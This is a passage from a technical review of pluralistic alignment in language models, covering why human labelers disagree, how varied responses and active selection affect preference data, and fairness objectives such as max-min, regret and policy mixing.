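The largest gains were on the datasets with more varied labelers, but only for Pythia. The gamma version did much worse than DPO on Anthropic's data, which does not fit the paper's claim that the method behaves like DPO when preferences are uniform. The paper's fuller set of results gives plain DPO a win rate of 58.7% on PRISM with Pythia, instead of 51.1%. With that baseline, the gamma version's gain shrinks from 11 points to about 5. In the same set of results, a lognormal distribution kept fixed during training reached 63.5%, so it is unclear how much the method gains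 from learning the distribution.

On PRISM, MixDPO also increased the average difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses when every demographic group counted equally, which suggests that the benefit was not limited to the largest groups. Training took 2% longer than with DPO when MixDPO used the lognormal distribution and about 10% longer when it used the gamma distribution, so MixDPO is one of the ways to allow for some differences between people that need the least computation.

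Developers could also measure the strength of preferences more directly. Halpern and colleagues point out that the time a person takes to choose can contain information about intensity that the vote does not. A labeling website can record this time with almost no extra effort, although a slow answer may only mean that the responses were long.

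## Which responses should people compare, and whom should we ask?

Linked votes and a third option can reveal more about the people who choose, but only about differences between the responses they are shown. If every summary of the beach post is short, nobody can show a preference for long ones. The responses in a dataset therefore limit what a model can learn from it, whichever loss is used. We also have to choose whom to ask, because asking everyone about everything would cost too much.

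### Why people disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments behind two datasets whose makers had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, people disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. People had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

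The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and looked for the causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Task open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
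| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server, while the other imitated its command line.

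These figures suggest that errors explain only a minority of disagreements, so a robust loss that treats every disagreement as a flipped label would usually correct labels that weren't mistakes. The exact shares are less certain. Three researchers independently labeled the causes of disagreement in 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Someone labeling causes can also find a plausible reason for a vote that was really a slip.

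Standard reward models hardly distinguish disputed pairs from clear ones. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels gave the two responses scores that differed by 1.57 points when people agreed, and by 1.34 points when people strongly preferred opposite responses. Models that predict a range of scores did somewhat better. Given one strongly disputed pair and one other pair, the best of them identified the disputed one 65% of the time, compared with 57% for a version that used Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss function.

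AI judges used in place of people have the same problem. An AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed on and in 73% of the pairs they clearly agreed on. When people were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### What 21 models leave out

People can also disagree about values that none of the responses express. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips or help with a difficult conversation, and picked one of four responses to each.

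Most prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and tolerance. For each prompt, the researchers picked one response for each end of the dimension and one balanced response, and added Llama 3.3 70B's ordinary answer as the fourth option.

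Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their choices, scored 0 for traditional or survival, 0.5 for balanced and 1 for secular-rational or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country but differed little between countries, so nationality would be a poor guide to what a user wants in response to such prompts.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4o placed the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' averages were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

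The 41% figure probably exaggerates how badly the models serve people, because the main analysis excludes every choice of the ordinary Llama answer. That answer accounted for 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers left these choices out because the Llama answer was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, so including it would have given those values two of the four options. When they included it, the scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

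Chance may also explain some of the variation between people. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each American has about three choices left on each dimension after excluding the Llama answer. Someone who chose at random among the other three responses would then score 0.17 or lower, or 0.83 or higher, 30% of the time. The models' scores are averages over all the prompts, so they vary much less by chance.

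### Asking one model for four different answers

Models usually write the responses in a dataset independently of one another. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt this way, at least one was traditional for 15% of prompts and at least one was survival-oriented for 30%, averaged across models. If every answer were equally likely to be traditional, that likelihood would be 4%, and only 8% of random pairs would contrast a traditional answer with another kind. Votes on the other 92% would not show whether people want traditional answers. More random sampling did not reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

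Their remedy, negatively correlated sampling, makes an answer less likely to appear in a set that already has a similar one. In practice, a single model is told to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values". The instruction names no particular values, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%.

To test whether this helps training, the researchers used 6,071 opening prompts from PRISM, a dataset built from conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). They compared three sets of responses to these prompts: PRISM's original responses, independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and deliberately varied responses from the same Llama model. In each run, a GPT-4o judge labeled the responses according to one of the four values,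 then compared the trained model's answers with its answers before training. The table gives the average win rates over the four values and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
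| Group relative policy optimization | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Adding 20 more models improved the results by only 2 to 4 points, while asking one model for varied answers improved them by 10 to 26 points. The researchers describe the fine-tuned models' win rates as rising from near chance to about 70–90%, but individual results ranged from 55% to 96%. Win rates were 55% to 70% for secular-rational values, which the models already favored.

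No people took part in these training tests. Using the same judge for labeling and testing is reasonable because the tests examined whether a model could learn the judge's preference from the responses at all. But every label in a run favored the same value, so the tests do not show how well training represents a divided population. The results for group relative policy optimization are also harder to interpret, because the researchers often used a stronger KL penalty with the independent responses to stop the models from collapsing into refusals.

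Deliberately varying the responses can also cause problems. The bound that Oko and colleagues proved for RLHF with clipped rewards weakens as the data move away from what the reference model would write, and responses written under an instruction to vary are probably further away. The instruction also changes the mix of alternatives, which affects the Borda ranking. Developers who ask for variety in values may get little variety in length or format, the most common causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2.

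### Community Alignment, PRISM and HH-RLHF

Zhang, Milli and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset from varied responses, using labelers from the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, labelers chose among three varied responses and one ordinary one. In later turns, all four were varied. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

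| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Choices linked to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Researchers can use the prompts with at least ten labelers to measure how opinion splits on a single question. They cannot do this with PRISM, because its participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that the topics people chose depended partly on who they were, so a difference in ratings may come from the questions as well as the people. Chidambaram and colleagues' method for inferring hidden types assumes that people's topics do not depend on who they are.

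PRISM has more information about how strongly people feel. Participants rated up to four responses with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100, and described their background and values in a survey. Nearly everyone considered factual answers important, but opinions varied widely on whether a model's values should match the user's (mean 54 out of 100, standard deviation 26). The scores are difficult to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 90. Different ways of collecting feedback also often give inconsistent data and can bias evaluations, according to the UCLA dissertation *Challenges and Methods for Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Preferences*.

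Neither dataset fully represents the public. PRISM has census-matched samples for the United Kingdom and the United States, but its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment has a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. All its labelers had to know some English, and 42% of the American ones had at least begun a graduate degree.

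PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £15,750 in total. Community Alignment's labelers earned between $28 and $90 an hour, so larger datasets of this kind can be expensive.

### Choosing informative comparisons

Active selection tries to save money by collecting labels only where they are likely to teach the model most. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, estimate how often each possible reply would beat a typical one. They also estimate the uncertainty, by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the result changes. Each prompt then gets the score

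(highest optimistic estimate of any reply) − (highest pessimistic estimate of any reply).

Suppose the packing list beats a typical reply to the beach post 60% of the time, give or take 5 points, and the joke does so 50% of the time, give or take 20. The joke has the highest optimistic estimate, 70%, and the list has the highest pessimistic estimate, 55%. The prompt's score is the difference, 0.15. The method selects the prompts with the highest scores. For each one, it pairs the reply with the highest optimistic estimate, here the joke, with a random reply from the fine-tuned model for comparison.

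In a simplified setting, Mehta and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T comparisons, so halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. This guarantee doesn't extend to the worst-served person, because the method learns a win rate pooled across people. Once it has established that people split 50/50 between two responses, it doesn't go on to identify who prefers which.

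With limited labels, they report improvements of more than 13% compared with choosing at random. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B on labels from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o judged the results, which they describe as somewhat noisy. On quiz questions, the win rate hardly changed, but the model more often declined to answer when it would have been wrong.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent improvement over random selection from a different selection rule. The rule first chooses the prompts for which the policy's output is most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. On models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, the two methods had about the same win rates, but each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long with the rule.

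Active selection did prevent some failures in the weakest model, Gemma 2B. With one of the AI judges, random selection lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection left the score unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already so informative that a random sample is enough. Alternatively, the responses may have been too similar for any selection to help much, in which case generating more varied responses would be more useful than choosing carefully among existing ones.

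### Choosing whose preferences to collect

An AI model can supply the labels that people do not, but it predicts some people's choices better than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allocates a limited number of human labels by how much each would improve a measure of social welfare. In this measure, a person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them, and a human label counts as having no error.

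The value of collecting one label is approximately proportional to

s · w · (U + 0.5)^(k − 1).

Here, s is the expected error of the AI label, w is the priority of the person, and k determines how much extra weight people with poor labels get. (Ding and colleagues write ρ for k.) At k = 1, only s and w matter. At k = −5, a person with a utility of 0.77 gets 58% more weight than one with 0.87. The method picks the most valuable label, updates that person's estimated utility and repeats until the budget runs out.

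The expected error has to come from other models, since nobody knows the true answer yet. If the labeling model gives a probability p that a person prefers the first response, and larger models give μ on average, then

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.4, s is 0.49. If the larger models also predict 0.9, s falls to 0.09, and the method is unlikely to select this comparison, even though the squared error is 0.81 if the person prefers the second response. The method therefore favors comparisons on which models disagree and can miss errors that all of them share. The 21 models in the Meta study tended to express the same values, so shared errors may be common.

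The experiments used synthetic personas instead of people, and the "human" labels came from the dataset. The table shows the average utility, in percent, for the African personas when 20% of comparisons had "human" labels. The priority group was a random tenth of the personas.

| Labels | Everyone | Worst-served 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20% chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
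| 20% selected, equal priority | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20% selected, double priority for the group and k = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Selection helped the worst-served personas most when everyone had equal priority. Doubling the priority group's weight shifted labels away from the other personas, and setting k = −5 only partly offset this.

Ding and colleagues next used DPO to train policies that receive a persona's profile along with each prompt. Policies trained only on AI labels predicted preferences less accurately than those trained only on true labels. Using true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the average gap when the double-priority setting selected the comparisons, and 40–49% when they were selected by the model's uncertainty. For the worst-served tenth, the double-priority setting closed 72–105% of the gap.

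The method could therefore replace four-fifths of the human labels with a small loss in accuracy, although three large models must first predict every comparison. It beat an earlier active-selection method by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average and 0.7 to 1.3 points for the worst-served. On two of the datasets, changing who had priority altered the trained policy's results by at most 0.13 points, so finding labels that the AI was likely to get wrong mattered more than choosing whom to prioritize.

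In a small test, 13 people ranked responses from four policies by how well they suited a written persona. The policy trained with selected labels had an average rank of 2.30, about the same as the one trained on all true labels (2.31) and better than the one trained with randomly chosen labels (2.75). The fully labeled policy came first in 38% of cases, compared with 27% for the policy trained with selected labels. Because the raters were judging from a written persona, they could not say whether the people it describes would be satisfied.

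### Better comparisons or better losses?

The Meta tests used the same methods to train on different sets of responses, which allows a direct comparison. With independent responses from one model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and group relative policy optimization scored within 4 points of each other on average. Switching to varied responses improved their scores by 18 to 26 points. Li's comparison of DPO variants also suggests that developers with ordinary data have little to gain from a new loss. The evidence for selecting comparisons from an existing pool is much weaker than the evidence for making the pool more varied.

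The training method matters more when the responses vary. The gap between supervised fine-tuning and DPO then grew from 4 to 12 points. Combining everyone's votes into one score also becomes riskier, because varied responses can bring out strong, opposite preferences like those that led DPO to rank the medium summary first. Developers who collect more varied responses therefore have more reason to record who chose which response and to use a loss that accounts for this information.

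## How can one model treat different groups fairly?

Even if developers know exactly what each group wants, they still have to decide how much one group should give up for another. Suppose two equally large groups ask for advice about a first date, and the model must always give both the same kind of reply. Group 1 likes detailed replies, while Group 2 prefers short ones but values no reply at more than 0.5.

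| | Detailed plan | Long list | Short list | One line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Utility for group 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Lowest | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Largest regret | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The detailed plan has the highest average utility. The short list has the highest product of utilities, also called Nash welfare. The one-line reply has the highest utility for whichever group is worse off, which is the max-min or egalitarian goal. A group's regret is the utility it loses by not getting its favorite reply, and the long list has the smallest maximum regret.

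Power means connect three of these goals:

((u₁^p + u₂^p)/2)^(1/p).

When p = 1, the power mean of the groups' utilities is their average. As p approaches 0, it ranks replies by the product of the utilities, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility. In the example, the plan ranks first for p between 1 and 0.76, the long list between 0.76 and 0.32, the short list between 0.32 and about −5.3, and the one-line reply below that.

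These goals often lead to the same choice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from two-player games, compares maximizing the average payoff, the worse-off player's payoff, and the product of the two players' payoffs, measured from each player's lowest possible payoff. All three goals gave the same outcomes in 90% of its scenarios. However, each game has only four outcomes, while a language model can choose among many degrees of compromise.

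The best-known argument for the average is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold: individuals and society both rank lotteries by the standard axioms of expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The paper adds that the theorem does not apply directly to its own utilities, which describe definite outcomes rather than lotteries.

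Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example that favors max-min and the product over the average. Half of the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. All three responses tie on average value and in pooled votes, but B has both the highest minimum and the highest product of the two groups' values. This result depends on judging single responses, because a policy that writes A half the time and C half the time also gives each group 0.5 on average.

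### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first prove a limit on what a single reward can achieve. Suppose 80% of people pick A over B 90% of the time, and the other 20% pick A 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 74%, which is 16 points from the majority's rate but 64 points from the minority's. With two groups, the pooled rate differs from a group's own rate by ε(1 − q), where ε is the difference between the two groups' rates and q is the group's share of the population.

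The proof assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. The weights that fit the pooled votes must then differ from those that fit the group by at least

ε(1 − q)/(4D),

where D is an upper limit on the size of the features. This leads to a lower bound on how much worse RLHF serves the group than a policy trained for that group alone. The bound is larger for small groups with unusual preferences, and it grows as 1/β² when the KL penalty weakens. The proof sketch squares the difference in rewards, while the final bound contains ε(1 − q) only to the first power, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact formula.

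Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. When two groups want opposite things, any one policy gives at least one of them less than it could have had, so the result does not show that max-min training would close the gap.

Their algorithm begins by sorting people into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each person to the reward model that gives that person's choices the highest probability, retrains each reward model on its own people, and repeats. It then trains one policy to maximise

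min over k of E[r_k(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_k is the reward of group k. At every step, it estimates which group gets the lowest average reward from the current policy and makes a PPO update for that group.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated majority of 80% that wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% that wanted short ones. The model wrote positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward, and reviews that were both positive and short when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. The conflict was easy to settle because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment.

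The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated users from pairs of groups with different preferences. By the fourth round of sorting, the algorithm had placed every user in the right group. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the figures were 72% and 42%. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained policy's responses over the original model's, with the larger group first.

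| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its rewards from equally large groups, so the middle column is the fairest comparison. Its advantage in that column is between 0.8 and 8 points. MaxMin-RLHF has the higher win rate in all six comparisons, but each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points because there were only 50 test prompts.

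### Group-robust preference optimization

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for every group and then PPO. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid both by applying the worst-case principle to the DPO loss:

min over π of max over g of L_DPO(π, D_g),

where D_g contains the comparisons from group g. Developers have to know which group each comparison came from.

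Training keeps a weight for each group. After drawing a comparison, it multiplies the group's weight by the exponential of the product of the loss, a step size and a correction for the group's size. It then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and the group's weight scales the policy's update. If two equally large groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.31 and 1.31, five comparisons from each group with a step size of 0.1 change the weights to 27% and 73%. The extra computation is negligible, since DPO calculates the losses anyway.

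Each prompt also names the group, so the model can answer each group differently. The paper's analysis shows that the policy that maximises the worst group's reward is then the same as the one from ordinary training, because improving the answers for one group need not harm another. The method therefore mainly helps groups whose preferences are hard to learn with limited data or model capacity. It has to balance conflicting preferences over a shared answer only if developers leave the group out of the prompt.

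A high loss also doesn't always mean that the model serves a group badly. If a group's members choose at random, no policy can bring their average loss below 0.69, and training may keep raising the group's weight without helping it. Jian and Yang point out that the method guards against changes in the mix of groups, but not against unknown shifts in opinion within a group.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a robust version of IPO with Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the chosen response was the most popular answer in a country, and the rejected response was another answer picked at random. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than plain IPO. It gave the most weight to the second and fifth groups, which were already difficult for the model before preference training. If the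 groups are numbered in the order above, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India and China, so correcting for group size alone would not have helped them.

Using each country's most popular answer hides disagreement within the country. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that it may lower average performance. They suggest mixing the average and worst-case losses but leave open how to choose the balance.

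### The smallest maximum regret

Max-min can sacrifice a lot for a group that is hard to please. In the opening example, choosing the one-line reply over the detailed plan costs group 1 half of its utility and gives group 2 only 0.3. Regret instead compares each group with the best that it could have had. Chidambaram and colleagues use this idea to combine the policies that they train for separate types of people. The regret of type k under a shared policy π is

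R_k(π) = E[r_k(y)] with y from π_k − E[r_k(y)] with y from π,

where π_k is the policy trained for that type. Only differences in reward matter, so β log(π_k/π_ref) can replace r_k, and no separate reward model is necessary.

Minimising the largest regret directly would require constant sampling from the shared policy and access to all the type-specific policies at once. Chidambaram and colleagues propose an approximation that needs less computation. It starts from the fine-tuned model and gives all types equal weight. After a few batches of DPO, it estimates each type's regret and gives more weight to the types with the most regret. In the next batches, each person's comparisons count according to the weights of the types that person probably belongs to. Each round still fits one policy to pooled comparisons, so, like the Borda rule, the method can be insensitive to strong preferences.

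### Mixing policies without retraining

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, combine existing policies instead of training a new one. Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization, follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. If the weights λ_k add up to 1, the best policy for the weighted reward Σ λ_k r_k is proportional to

π₁(y | x)^λ₁ · π₂(y | x)^λ₂ · … · π_K(y | x)^λ_K,

provided that training used the same reference model and the same β for every policy.

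Suppose one policy writes a detailed, a medium and a short reply 89%, 10% and 1% of the time, and another writes them 1%, 10% and 89% of the time. With equal weights, the combined policy writes them 33%, 35% and 33% of the time. Choosing one policy at random would produce the medium reply only 10% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities favors replies that neither policy makes very unlikely.

For a max-min goal, Wang and colleagues first normalise each group's reward by subtracting

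β log E[exp(r_k/β)],

with the average taken over the reference model's responses. This turns r_k into DPO's implicit reward, β log(π_k/π_ref). Substituting it into the max-min objective shows that a group's score is then −β · KL(π ‖ π_k). The method thus looks for the policy whose largest divergence from the groups' own policies is as small as possible, which makes it a form of min-max regret that includes the KL penalty.

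To find the weights, the algorithm starts with equal values and draws 40 responses from the reference model for each sampled prompt. It uses the probabilities that the policies assign to these responses to estimate how to adjust the weights. It never updates the policies.

Wang and colleagues split Anthropic's dialogue data into three parts and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO to be helpful, harmless or humorous. The table gives win rates against the reference model, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. Reward Soups averages the parameters of the three policies.

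| Method | Helpful, β = 0.5 | Harmless, β = 0.5 | Humorous, β = 0.5 | Lowest, β = 0.5 | Lowest, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 44.8% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% | 44.6% |
| Mixing Preference Optimization | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 46.3% |

Mixing had the highest minimum across the three goals at both penalties. At β = 0.1, however, Reward Soups had a higher average than mixing (53.5% against 51.2%), and every method made the model less helpful than before training. MaxMin-RLHF relied on three ready-made reward models, two of them based on GPT-2, so better ones might have narrowed the gap. The three "groups" in this comparison are criteria rather than people who disagree.

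Training three policies for mixing would take roughly 56 GPU-hours, compared with 83 for max-min training with three reward models. These estimates use the speeds that He and colleagues measured for DPO, reward models and PPO. If the policies already exist, mixing needs only a search for weights, which developers can skip by setting the weights themselves.

Some of the computation this saves is needed again when people use the model. The combined policy runs all three policies for every token, and three separate models with 7 billion parameters take up 42 GB in total. Low-rank adapters on a shared model would save most of that memory, but each token would still need three passes. Sampling usually multiplies the policies' probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole responses. A max-min policy or Reward Soups, by contrast, runs as a single model.

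Mixing is less convenient for other goals, such as power means, where changing the exponent normally requires retraining. *Projection Optimization* (2025) replaces such a goal with a series of weighted sums, so each step can use policies that are already trained. In a test with harmlessness and helpfulness as objectives, it came closer to its target than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in four of five settings. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) also describes building a small portfolio of policies that approximately covers a range of goals, so that people can compare the results before choosing a policy.

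### Are only weighted sums well defined?

Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons do not contain enough information to apply max-min or the product. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores doesn't change that person's choices, but it can change who counts as worst off. The table shows the opening example with different constants added, which leave every preference unchanged.

| Where zero lies | Lowest score: plan, long list, short list, one line | Max-min choice |
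|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 | One line |
| Each group's worst reply | 0, 0.15, 0.15, 0 | Long and short list tie |
| Each group's best reply | −0.30, −0.20, −0.35, −0.50 | Long list |
| Group 2's scores raised by 0.8 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 | Plan |

The average selects the plan in every row, because a constant changes every reply's average equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak regularity conditions, a rule whose ranking never depends on these constants must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Strictly, the rule only has to rank replies as a weighted sum does, as the exponential of that sum would.

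The theorem covers rules that score a response using only the groups' rewards for that response. It does not exclude regret, which also uses each group's reward for its favorite response. The constants cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other, but regret depends on which responses are available. If we add a joke that group 2 values at 0.9 and group 1 values at 0, the response with the smallest maximum regret changes from the long list to the short list, even though the joke is not chosen.

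Weighted sums assume that all groups' scores share a common unit. People's choices cannot confirm this, because fitted scores partly reflect how decisively people choose. If group 2 chooses twice as decisively as group 1, its fitted scores double, and the short list has the highest average. Doubling one group's scores also doubles every product, so the product would still rank the replies in the same order. The product instead requires the groups' scores to share a common zero, and max-min requires both a common unit and a common zero.

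To make max-min meaningful, developers would have to learn how well off people are, not just which response they prefer. They could ask people to rate responses on a scale with described levels, such as "no better than no answer". They could also include "no answer" as an option in comparisons and set its value to zero for everyone. This gives each person a zero point, but treating those points as equally good for different people is still an ethical judgment. A group could also exaggerate by rating everything low, which would make it look worst off. Zhong and colleagues cite work showing that such methods may not reward honest answers.

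An egalitarian can reply that missing data call for collecting more data, not changing the goal. If one group can barely use a model, it matters that this group is worse off, even if comparisons cannot reveal it. Shirali and colleagues partly agree. They call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and say that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A weighted sum allows this, but someone has to identify the disadvantaged without relying on comparisons. Ordinary RLHF doesn't avoid the choice either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that anonymous votes only sidestep the question of which rule to use.

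Another problem with max-min, even with perfect data, is that it doesn't account for group size. If group 2 made up 1% of users, max-min would still select the one-line reply, and average utility would be 0.50 instead of 0.99. Developers who use max-min therefore have to justify which groups they recognise.

### Evidence from real populations

Most of the experiments above used simulated users or treated criteria as groups. In 2026, Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on real people's choices and examined the results by demographic group. But MixDPO isn't designed to help the worst-served group, so these tests don't show whether max-min training would help that group.

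Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works available by October 2026. Only 29 both stated a pluralistic goal and tied it to an identifiable human population. The survey also shows why overall agreement is a poor test of fairness. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group choose option A, a model that predicts 20% and 80% instead will correctly predict 50% for the whole population but be wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

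Checking smaller groups makes such errors visible but leaves fewer people in each group. Dividing PRISM's 1,500 participants equally by six age bands, two genders and five religions would put 25 people in each of 60 groups. With one comparison per person, a group's win rate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Even if the true rate were 50% in every group, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 27%, and max-min training would concentrate on a group whose rate was low only by chance. Developers can merge small groups or pull their estimates towards the average, but both weaken the protection that max-min is supposed to give the smallest groups.

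## Can each user be served differently at low cost?

A model that gives everyone the same kind of answer has to trade off one group's preferences against another's. Answering people differently avoids many of these trade-offs, but storing a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each of a million users would take 14 petabytes. Efficient methods therefore share nearly everything between users and store only a short description of each one.

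### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose someone asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Half of the residents support a ban, 30% would rather charge drivers a fee, and 20% want no change. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways a model could respond fairly to this disagreement.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, so it would explain all three positions. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a requested perspective, such as that of a shopkeeper who depends on passing trade. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does,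 so it would support the ban in half its conversations.

Each approach has weaknesses. Listing every position requires long answers and can create a false balance if the range is too wide. Steering requires deciding which perspectives to allow. Matching a population requires choosing which population, and the model will repeat harmful opinions as often as that population holds them. Matching is useful for simulating a survey, but it would give a resident who wants advice one position at random. The aims can also conflict, since a model that always lists all three positions does not reproduce the 50/30/20 split.

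Wu and Bodhwani stress that each aim needs its own kind of evidence. If a model's answer changes when the prompt mentions a group, that does not show that the new answer represents the group faithfully.

Ordinary alignment seems to make models less distributionally pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of people in several countries, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. The distance between Llama 2 13B and American respondents was 0.37 before alignment and 0.53 after, compared with 0.26 between American and Japanese respondents. The aligned models also concentrated their answers on fewer options, so the unaligned models may have come closer partly because their answers were more spread out, rather than because they represented public opinion better.

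Overton pluralism saves computation in one respect, because a single model can serve everyone without any data about them. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with models for particular communities and used another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives directly. Someone who wants a short answer in a particular style still needs a model that adapts to them.

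### Changing the weights on shared goals

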